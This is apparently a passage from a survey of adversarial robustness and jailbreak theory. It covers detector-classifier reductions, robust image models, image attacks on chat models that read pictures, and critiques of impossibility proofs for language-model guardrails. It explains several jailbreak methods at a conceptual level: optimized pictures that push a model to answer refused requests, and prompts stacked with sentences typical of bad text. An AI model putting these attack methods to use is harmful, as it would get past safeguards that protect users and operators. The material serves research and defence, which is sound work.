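If computing time is ignored, rejecting a suspicious input is easier than classifying it correctly by at most a factor of two in distance. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by showing how to turn a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. The new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the input it received for a point that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The original input is one such point, so the search succeeds. Every other candidate is within ε of the original, so if the detector accepts it, its label must be right. The robust classifier therefore exists, although its search could take an enormous amount of time.

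Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built, which is a good reason to doubt the claims.

The signature construction avoids this barrier because its detector stops only polynomial-time attackers. Tramèr's search would also find forged signatures. But abstention can fail against polynomial-time attackers too. In a task from Gluch and colleagues, each ordinary input contains a readable bit and an encryption of the same bit, which is the correct label. An attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another beside it. Without the private key, no fast defender can tell whether the two match. Every fast defender is therefore wrong about half the time on these inputs and can't flag them more often than ordinary ones.

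Refusals are easier in one respect, because refusing an altered harmful request is right whether or not the system detects the alteration. The only drawback of refusing more is that the system also turns away harmless requests. To withstand every change of length up to r by an attacker with unlimited computing, the system must refuse everything within r of a harmful input, including harmless requests. If the data are Gaussian and 1% of inputs are harmful, a radius of 2.33 would mean refusing at least about half of all harmless requests. Against attackers with limited computing, the system could refuse less, since it only has to refuse the altered inputs they can find.

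When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests with pictures each day, and 1,000 of the pictures are optimized to defeat a refusal. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 950 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms each day.

| Invented daily traffic | Flagged | Not flagged |
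|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks | 950 | 50 |
| 9,999,000 other requests | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

If the service refuses everything flagged, about 99% of the refusals go to people who did nothing wrong. For even half of the refusals to stop attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. An attacker can also try again, and if each new picture had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give better than even odds that at least one would.

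The service could instead send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check, which would handle only about 1% of the traffic. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made mistakes independently of it, the service would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests a day and still stop about 900 attacks. But their mistakes would probably be related, because different detectors often flag the same odd-looking pictures.

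### What signed inputs have that real ones lack

In the signature construction, an honest party signs each input before the attacker can change it. A chat model's user usually writes the request and chooses any images, so there may be no earlier, trusted version. A signature also shows only that the input hasn't changed since it was signed, and an attacker can sign a harmful request.

If every input comes with a fresh key, anyone can create a key pair, sign an optimized picture and submit a valid input. The construction rules this out only by limiting how many bits the attacker may change from an honest original, and chat users face no such limit. A fixed key built into cameras would be harder to get around, but people crop, resize and compress their photographs, and any of these changes would invalidate an ordinary signature. A system that refused every picture without a valid signature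 would refuse most of the pictures people send.

Signatures are more promising for AI agents that read documents on a user's behalf. An attacker may hide instructions in a document that someone else wrote. If the publisher signs the document, the agent can detect later changes, but not instructions that were already there when the publisher signed, such as a hostile comment on a web page.

In their 2019 paper, Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of protection. They are hopeful because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its size, and because some trained models seem to resist the known attacks better than anyone can prove. But a large number of possibilities doesn't make the search hard if the attacker can follow a gradient. A signature check provides no gradient, because a nearly correct signature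 fails just as a random one does. A refusal learned by gradient descent, however, usually changes gradually as the input changes, and an attacker can follow those changes.

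## What trained image models and image-reading chat models withstand

Researchers compare attack-resistant image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as safe if the network classifies it correctly and no attack finds a slightly altered version that the network misclassifies. Other attacks might succeed where these four fail, so each score is an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack.

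### The most robust classifiers so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust network in each of four categories. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Photographs and attacker's limit | Most robust network, no attack | Same network, under attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
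|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues' network correctly classified 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs under attack, and by 2023 the record was about 71%. All four networks in the table date from 2024, and as of July 2026 the leaderboard listed nothing newer, which may reflect fading interest as much as difficulty.

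A classifier that always gave the same answer would be right on about 0.1% of ImageNet photographs, so 62% is far above chance. Here again, photographs differ from the tasks built from cryptography. But the five worlds require a classifier to be right on 99% of each class under attack, and no network in the table comes close to that.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet network is 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, though part of that gap comes from its design. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found an average gap of 4 to 14 points, depending on the category.

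Some of this loss of accuracy may come from the training method. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation changes how the network classifies them. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training barely affected the network's final robustness, but it could raise ordinary accuracy. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust. Their training method, based on this finding, improved the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 and two other collections of small photographs. This favours world 5, since a loss that a better method can reduce is not mathematically necessary.

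### Proved radii are smaller

Randomized smoothing proves robustness instead of testing it against known attacks. Suppose the noise added to each number has standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label. Then no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the winning label. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the safe radius is 1.16.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a finite number of copies. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. More noise would allow a larger radius but also hide the content of the picture.

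*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the best earlier results. On CIFAR-10, smoothing methods guarantee a correct answer for about 60% of photographs when the change to the photograph has a total length of at most 0.5, and for about 40% when the limit is 1.0. At a length of 0.5, the best leaderboard network is right on 87% under attack. Although these are different networks, the comparison shows the gap between the share of photographs proved safe and the share that known attacks have failed to break. Stronger attacks or better proofs could narrow that gap.

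On ImageNet, the best method that Emmanouilidis and colleagues list guarantees 67% of photographs against changes of length up to 1, and 42% against changes of length up to 2. It cleans each noisy copy with an image generator before classifying it, and takes 36 minutes per photograph. Their own classifier takes under three minutes and reaches 46% and 31% at the same lengths, but its radii are not strictly proved because it relies on an estimate of how quickly the network's features change.

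On ImageNet, the leaderboard allows each number in an image to change by up to 4/255, which means the change to a 224 by 224 colour image can have a length of up to 6.1. A guarantee up to length 2 covers a change of only 1.3/255 to every number. So the proofs are evidence against worlds 1 and 2 for many photographs, but only at radii well below those that researchers usually test.

### How far more computation would go

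Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial photographs and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. B and E are lower when the artificial photographs look more like real ones.

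The formula led directly to better networks because it implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters correctly classified 71.6% of photographs under attack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. A larger run reached 73.7%, a record at the time.

If the formula holds at larger scales, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations. From there, each tenfold increase in computation would add about two percentage points on average.

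Those gains take a great deal of computation, but this doesn't look like the barrier in world 4. Intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the input. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the input at 3,072 numbers, so their results can't show whether that growth is exponential. Also, every increase in computation helps a little on CIFAR-10, whereas in the hidden-subspace task extra computation is useless to a statistical query learner until it has an exponential amount.

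A slow and steady curve fits both world 5 with an inefficient training method and the milder version of world 4, in which some of the robust patterns stay hidden. The figure of 10³⁰ comes from extrapolating over almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes that nobody improves the method, so it is a reason to look for better algorithms rather than a forecast.

Scaling up ordinary training does not reliably make image models robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On photographs damaged by blur, noise and the like, the lowest error rate was 9.6%, for a model trained on 142 million images. Four models trained on 22 billion images had error rates between 17% and 38%. Such damage isn't designed to defeat a particular model, so even a low error rate is weak evidence that a model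 would withstand images optimized to fool it.

### Altered photographs that people misread

The ceiling is near 90% because people misclassify some of the altered photographs too. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered photographs, and they asked three people to classify those 2,629. On average the people were right about 64% of the time, roughly 25 points lower than on the original versions. If they had classified all the other altered photographs correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

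The researchers judged that 727 of the photographs no longer recognizably showed the labelled object. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. An attack on a robust network apparently has to change what the picture shows, and a change of 8/255 per number is sometimes enough to do that in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Without the 727 photographs, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.5% and people's to 96.5%.

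The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attacks targeted the network, so attacks designed for people might have lowered the human score further.

Still, the result shows that the choice of definition matters at a commonly used radius. By the original-label standard, a classifier shown a horse turned into a dog must still answer "horse". No classifier that agrees with people could be right on 99% of these photographs. This isn't quite world 1, because a classifier might detect traces of the horse that people miss, but detecting them would be an odd goal for engineers.

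Refusals don't have this problem when the harm is in the typed request, because the correct decision then stays the same no matter how much someone alters an attached picture.

### How many images a network puts in each class

People and networks also differ about images that show nothing at all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected images that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence, each found by a search that started from random static. They then estimated the number of directions in which the images vary, using

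(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this measure equals k. It is about 10 for photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat". Nearly all of those images look like static to a person.

Across 18 networks, accuracy under attack rose as this number fell, but even the most robust networks averaged about 250. The search produced pictures people could recognize only in a few classes with the lowest values, such as deer at 80. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't be robust until its classes are about as narrow as people's, because a region that fills most of the space is close to every image.

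Part of the correlation comes from the measurement method. The search stops once the network is 90% confident, which for a fragile network happens close to the starting point. The collected images are therefore still mostly static, and static varies in every direction. So the number partly measures how far the search had to go, which is a kind of robustness. Robust networks are also typically only 60% to 70% confident about real photographs, which makes the 90% threshold harder for them to reach.

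The comparison shows that today's robust networks are far from the limit set by the data. It's consistent with the earlier finding that photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, and it counts against world 1. It doesn't help distinguish world 4 from world 5, because it describes the classes networks have learned, not how hard it is to learn narrower ones.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand changes of 4/255 and found that robust networks can still sort images differently from people.

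### The law of robustness

Networks may be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. A model with a small L can't change its decision abruptly.

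With n training examples, d numbers in each input and p parameters, any model that fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow has, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

Inputs here typically have length about 1, so a robust model needs an L of around 1, and therefore about nd parameters. Fitting the labels without regard to smoothness takes only about n parameters.

The proof uses concentration of measure again. Suppose each label is −1 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. On concentrated data, a smooth function is close to its average on nearly every input, so it is rarely near −1 on some inputs and near 1 on others. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of matching all the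 labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

This number of parameters is also enough, because one can place a smooth bump at each of the n training examples, with its height set to the example's label. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, for a total of n(d + 1). Compressing a large trained network into a small one doesn't avoid the law either, because the bound applies to the small network however it was made.

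Bubeck and Sellke give a rough estimate for ImageNet, which has about 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. The numbers in a photograph are far from independent, so the effective dimension is lower. If it is a hundred times lower, or 2,000, then nd (the number of images times the effective dimension) is 28 billion. ImageNet networks trained to be robust had between 100 million and a billion parameters at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust networks might not exist yet because nobody had built one large enough.

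They call this estimate highly speculative, with good reason. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the bound with its constants, which include a division by 512. If the model's average squared error is 0.1 below the noise level, the theorem requires fewer than 100,000 parameters for L = 1, even with all 200,000 dimensions counted. The scaling may be right, but the proof doesn't show that current networks are too small.

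The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can avoid it by stopping the training earlier. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 50,000 real photographs of 3,072 numbers each give an nd of 154 million, yet a network with 79 million parameters did better than one with 267 million. This may be because a network that sees each of 100 million artificial photographs only once has little chance to memorize individual labels.

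*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data that aren't concentrated and to labels without noise. But every version sets only a lower limit on model size and doesn't guarantee that a large enough model will be robust. The number of parameters, nd, is also polynomial, so the law doesn't support worlds 1 or 2. For refusals, the noise would be disagreement among the people who label borderline requests, and developers have little reason to train a model until it reproduces every disagreement.

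### Why pictures are harder to defend than text

A chat model that reads images has an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. The language model processes these features together with the words of the prompt. An attacker can optimize a picture so that its features make the model answer a request it would refuse as text alone.

An attacker can change text only by replacing one word or symbol with another, and the effect of a replacement is hard to predict. In a picture, the attacker can change the numbers by tiny amounts and use the gradient to predict how each change affects the output. The effects also add up. If all 150,528 numbers in a picture influence the decision equally, small changes that all push the decision in the same direction have 388 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size.

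An attacker also has far more altered pictures than altered texts to choose from. Changing each colour value in a given picture by at most 4/255 can produce about 10^143,600 distinct pictures, whereas adding 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 to a text gives 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The features of an altered picture need not match those of any real picture or sentence, so a model may never have been trained to refuse when those features are present.

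### Robust image encoders

Adversarial training of the encoder helps a great deal. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, compared three versions of LLaVA, an openly available chat model that reads images:

- the ordinary version, which had no adversarial training;
- FARE-LLaVA, whose encoder had a short round of adversarial training at 2/255 per number;
- Delta2-LLaVA, whose encoder had adversarial training from the start on web-scale data, and whose chat training also used attacked pictures, both at 8/255.

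On a standard test of questions about pictures, the three versions answered 0%, 23% and 61% of the questions correctly under attack. The two robust versions are less accurate on unaltered pictures. In a multiple-choice test with 200 unaltered photographs, they scored about 62%, while the ordinary version scored 69.5%.

McDonald and colleagues then tested whether an instruction could help a model resist. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model give a wrong one-word answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The prompt could include a true description of the object and an instruction to trust this text over the picture. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker's search needed across 12 cases.

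| Model | 16/255, no instruction | 16/255, description repeated five times | 64/255, no instruction | 64/255, description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | no success in 100 | no success in 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The instruction helped the most robust model considerably but the ordinary model only a little. A second test, in which the model was told to ignore text in a picture, showed the same pattern. The likely reason is that a model can't apply an instruction to a picture once the attack has scrambled the features.

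At 64/255 the instruction only delays the attacker, who still succeeds but needs 63 steps instead of 25. But the successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA looked different from those on the ordinary model. When the attacker wanted the answer "cube" for a picture of a football, the search visibly turned the ball into a cube, while the attacks on the ordinary model looked like noise and left the ball round.

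None of these tests involved harmful requests, so they are indirect evidence about refusals. They are still encouraging, because if a robust encoder forces attackers to change what a picture shows, they would need a picture whose visible content leads the model to comply. A person or a second model could recognize many such pictures. But Delta2-LLaVA's results are already much weaker when the limit on changes to the image is 64/255 than when it is 16/255, and real attackers have no such limit.

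The rise from 0% to 61%, like the record of image classifiers, fits either world 5 or the milder version of world 4.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Attackers often have no access to the inner workings of the target model, so it matters whether a picture optimized against one model also works on another. McDonald and colleagues used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to mislead a group of freely available models. They gave these photographs to five models that weren't used to make them, and also asked each model to reason step by step before answering.

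| Model | Unaltered | Altered | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The first three models chose among 30 answers, and the last two, which are much larger, chose among 1,000. The attack carried over to every model that hadn't been adversarially trained. Size alone doesn't make a model robust, since Qwen lost more than three quarters of its accuracy despite having 72 billion parameters, more than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet.

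The altered photographs had no effect on Delta2-LLaVA's score, which suggests that attacks carry over mainly between models that rely on the same fragile patterns. The model isn't immune, though, since the earlier tests showed that an attacker with full access to it can do much better.

Theory allows for attacks that transfer between models but doesn't explain why they work so well. With one choice of constants in Gluch and colleagues' theorem, an attack on all weaker defenders is guaranteed to cause errors on only about 10% of inputs. Measured losses in accuracy are much larger.

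### Longer reasoning

McDonald and colleagues cite experiments from early 2025 by Zaremba and others on OpenAI's reasoning models, in which the success rate of several text attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer before answering. The success rate of attacks using the Attack-Bard photographs fell much less, from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning protects a model only if the model is already somewhat robust. They let InternVL 3.5, an openly available reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, use up to thousands of words of reasoning per picture. The reasoning added little protection until they gave the model's image encoder a short round of adversarial training. In one example, an altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model reasoned that the snout was absent and answered wrongly,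 while the version with the retrained encoder mentioned the snout 28 times.

The evidence from the table is weaker than it first appears. With reasoning, FARE-LLaVA gained 9.5 points on the altered photographs and ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5. The researchers count only FARE-LLaVA's gain as statistically significant, but the two gains differ by just six photographs. Delta2-LLaVA gained 11 points on altered photographs and 10.5 on unaltered ones, so reasoning made it more accurate in general, not specifically more resistant to attack. The tests with repeated descriptions support the argument better because the attacker in those tests targeted each model directly.

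Reasoning may help more with refusals than with naming objects. If the typed request is harmful on its own, a model could recognize that from the words and ignore the picture. But reasoning can't replace the features of a weevil that the encoder has lost, and refusals have the same weakness when the harm depends on the picture.

Wu and others (2025), cited by McDonald and colleagues, found that longer reasoning can also make attacks more dangerous when the attacker can read that reasoning or when the model acts on its own.

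## Impossibility claims about language-model guardrails, and a government's demand

Most of the theorems discussed so far concern classifiers and have to be adapted before they apply to chat models. Since 2023, researchers have also proved theorems directly about language models, with blunter conclusions. One theorem is called "Jailbreak is unavoidable". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Each conclusion depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook, and one doesn't follow from its proof. The issue became practical in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models after apparently learning of a jailbreak.

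### Behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and describe the trained model as a mixture of two sources of text:

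P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ produces bad text and P₊ produces good text. The weight α is P₋'s share of the mixture before the model receives a prompt, and safety training lowers α.

A prompt changes the weights of P₋ and P₊, because the model continues a text according to how likely each source is to have written the text so far. An attacker can therefore raise the weight of P₋ by supplying sentences typical of it. Suppose each such sentence is typically 2.7 times as likely to come from P₋ as from P₊. If α is one in a million, 14 sentences bring the odds to about even, and 19 give P₋ a weight of more than 99%. If training reduces α to one in a billion, the attacker needs only seven more sentences.

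The required prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so a long enough prompt works for any α above zero. Real models can read only a limited amount of text, but that limit gives little protection. If a model could read 50,000 sentences, the attacker's prompt would fit unless α were below about 10^(−21,700).

With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extended the result to models that begin every conversation with a fixed safety instruction, and to attackers who can send many messages but only short ones. Generating several answers and keeping the best one doesn't guarantee safety either, because a long enough prompt makes all of them bad. Wolf and colleagues also used prompts built by this method to produce bad behaviour in LLaMA models. Their preliminary measurements suggested that safety training makes the two sources easier to tell apart. If so, each bad sentence would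 be stronger evidence for P₋, and the attacker would need fewer of them.

The theorem requires each additional bad sentence to keep favouring P₋, the bad source, however many the model has already read. That is plausible for a model that continues documents, since ten pages of abuse make an eleventh likely. It is less plausible for a chat model trained on many conversations in which a user writes something vile or dangerous and the assistant declines. Such messages from users are then also likely under the good source, so they are no longer evidence for the bad one. The theorem doesn't determine how far training achieves this, so it has to be measured.

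The theorem does not apply to a model that refuses everything, because such a model's α is zero. It needs no usefulness condition to exclude this case, since it covers only behaviour that training has left possible. It also covers only text that the model itself produces, so it would not apply to a system in which a separate program deleted every harmful answer, if anyone could build one. Where its assumptions hold, the result is worrying because the proof contains a method of attack that takes little effort to use.

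### A lower bound that assumes training mostly fails

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a prompt into a concept, such as building a bomb, and a query, such as "Tell me how to" or a story about an imaginary world without ethics. The attacker may change the query but not the concept, which is a sensible limit on an attacker who works with text.

For a given harmful concept, suppose there are n possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The model's response to a prompt is then a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, which we can picture as a point in a space of such lists. The attacker succeeds if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. Su and colleagues assume that by rewording the query, the attacker can move the point a distance ε towards the harmful region. They prove that the chance of a jailbreak is at least

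1 − γV.

Here V is an upper limit on the share of the space that is both safe and out of the attacker's reach. The other factor, γ, measures how heavily training concentrates models there, compared with spreading them evenly across the space.

V can be extremely small. If there are 1,000 possible answers, half of them harmful, and p is 1%, only about one part in 10⁷⁰³ of the space is safe even before the attacker does anything. A developer who picked a point at random would almost certainly not get a safe model.

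Developers don't pick at random, however. If training always put the model in the safe and unreachable part, γ would be at least 1/V, and the guaranteed chance of a jailbreak would be zero or less. In general, the bound can't exceed the probability that training leaves the model within the attacker's reach. It is therefore informative only if training usually fails, so it can't show that training will fail. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which inspired this proof, had the same weakness when real images were tightly packed.

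Su and colleagues also assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety training. They mean to exclude useless models that give every request the same response, but the assumption also excludes a model that answers harmless requests normally and gives every harmful one the same refusal, which is roughly what developers want.

Su and colleagues have a good explanation of why harmful answers survive training. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The penalty keeps the model helpful, but it also preserves some harmful answers, because the earlier version answers harmful requests. For harmful requests only, they prompted the earlier version to follow ethical standards, which made it a safer model to stay close to.

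With this change, the average success rate of 11 kinds of attack fell from 42% to 37% on one set of harmful requests, and from 28% to 21% on another. A standard helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The reductions in attack success are modest, but they suggest that harmful answers survive partly because of a choice in the training method, which engineers can change.

### Gödel's theorem and finite sets of rules

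On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, wrote the proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

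Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns how far a string of symbols can be compressed. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of that length need a program nearly as long as the string itself. Chaitin showed that for any fixed system of proof, there is some large limit n such that the system can't prove, for any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than n.

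Suppose it could. We could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string needs a program longer than n bits, and prints that string. The search program has to contain n, but if n is a million, writing it down takes only 20 bits. The rest of the program has a fixed length. So for a large enough n, a program shorter than n bits would print a string that was proved to need a longer one, which is a contradiction.

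Vassilev applies this argument to the set of prompts that a policy blocks. The set is infinite because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. It therefore contains prompts whose shortest program is longer than n, but no checker can prove that any particular prompt is one of them. He concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the unprovable fact is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. Every prompt in the argument is, by definition, one that the policy blocks. For example, the rule "block every prompt that contains the word *bomb*" covers infinitely many prompts, and Chaitin's limit applies to them, but a one-line program enforces the rule perfectly. A system that refuses everything is an even simpler counterexample. No prompt gets through, yet the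 theorem still applies because it doesn't require the system to be useful.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text. This version assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible harmful prompts. That is surely true, but one rule can cover a vast number of prompts, as the bomb example shows. Also, in one of the proof's two cases, the statement about compression is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as satisfying the theorem, even though the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove.

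A better argument of this type might start from a kind of harm that no program can always recognize. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and similar limits apply to deciding whether a program will ever do damage. But a guardrail could still refuse any request it couldn't verify as safe, so the theorem would only limit how many harmless requests a safe system can answer.

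Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous, and people can ask for the same thing in endless ways. In his example, someone who asks to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use might want a history, a lecture or instructions for a theft. Attackers can also use poetry or role play, or lead up to a harmful request over several messages. This argument doesn't rely on Gödel, and it gives good reason to expect any fixed list of rules to miss something.

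He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. He also points out that his proof doesn't help attackers find a prompt that works. According to NIST's announcement, the aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, which is sensible whether or not some successful prompt always exists.

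### A defence that rewrites prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. They give every prompt a harm score and call it safe if the score is below some threshold. They prove that the rewriter can't have all three of these properties:

- it is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
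- it leaves safe prompts unchanged;
- it is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, so the only thing left to dispute is whether real defences meet the assumptions.

Suppose prompts lie along a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's position is its harm score, and prompts below 0.5 count as safe. The rewriter has to leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. The general proof works the same way. If the space of prompts has no gaps, the safe set must have an edge, and prompts on that edge are not themselves safe. A continuous rewriter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must leave those edge prompts unchanged too.

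This failure hardly matters if it occurs exactly at the threshold. A rewriter could change every prompt that scores above 0.5 into one that scores exactly 0.5. If a score of 0.4999 is acceptable, 0.5 is probably not disastrous. A stricter developer could bring every score above 0.45 down to 0.45, which would make every prompt safe. The only safe prompts this would alter are those that score between 0.45 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues agree that their basic theorem is harmless when the behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they recommend choosing a threshold where it is.

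In more than one dimension, continuity can severely limit what a rewriter can do. Suppose prompts are points on a plane, and the harmful ones form a round region surrounded by safe ones. If a continuous rewriter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, its rewrites must cover the whole harmful region, including the most harmful point. This follows from the no-retraction theorem, a classical result in topology, which implies that one can't press a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it. A slightly stricter threshold doesn't help, because the prompts it classes as harmful still form a region surrounded by safe ones. The obstacle is serious, but it depends on the assumption that the rewriter is continuous.

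### Refusals can be discontinuous

A refusal doesn't have to be continuous. On the line, a rewriter could leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replace all the others with the prompt at 0. This makes every prompt safe without changing any safe one, and an ordinary filter works the same way. Bhatt and colleagues use this example to show that their theorem needs continuity. They say the defences their theorems don't cover include blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, checks on the model's answers and safety training.

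Typed prompts also have gaps between them, so no prompt lies halfway between "bomb" and "comb". Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always extend a finite set of measured harm scores to a continuous function on a space without gaps. This is true, but a real rewriter only has to handle prompts that someone can type, and the unavoidable point on the edge may not be one of them.

Pictures come closer to meeting the assumption, because their pixel values can change in very small steps and a neural network's probability of refusing usually changes gradually with them. If a model almost always refuses with one picture attached and almost always complies with another, some blend of the two will make it refuse about half the time. But when the typed request is harmful on its own, there may be no picture that makes a good model comply, and so no boundary between refusing and complying for an attacker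 to find.

Bhatt and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem, in which some prompts stay strictly above the threshold after rewriting. It applies when the harm score rises much faster across the threshold than it changes along the paths on which the rewriter moves prompts. Such a rewriter does little to reduce the harm of the prompts it changes, so it isn't surprising that some harmful prompts remain.

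Their experiment illustrates this. They arranged prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, by how indirectly each prompt asks for something unsafe and how much it appeals to authority. They filled 82 cells, 66 of them unsafe, and calculated what various defences would do:

| Simulated defence | Unsafe cells afterwards |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 66 |
| Moves prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowers harm | 68 |
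| Can jump 1 grid step | 55 |
| Can jump 3 grid steps | 29 |
| Can jump 5 grid steps | 3 |
| Can jump 8 grid steps | 0 |

The theorem made a meaningful prediction only for the defence in the second row, which Bhatt and colleagues scored on a smoothed version of the grid. The theorem predicted that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. The jumping defences are discontinuous, and with enough reach they removed every unsafe cell. These results show how much depends on continuity, but they come from a calculation on a grid and don't show that anyone can rewrite real prompts so successfully.

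### Usefulness, lost information and the cost of attacks

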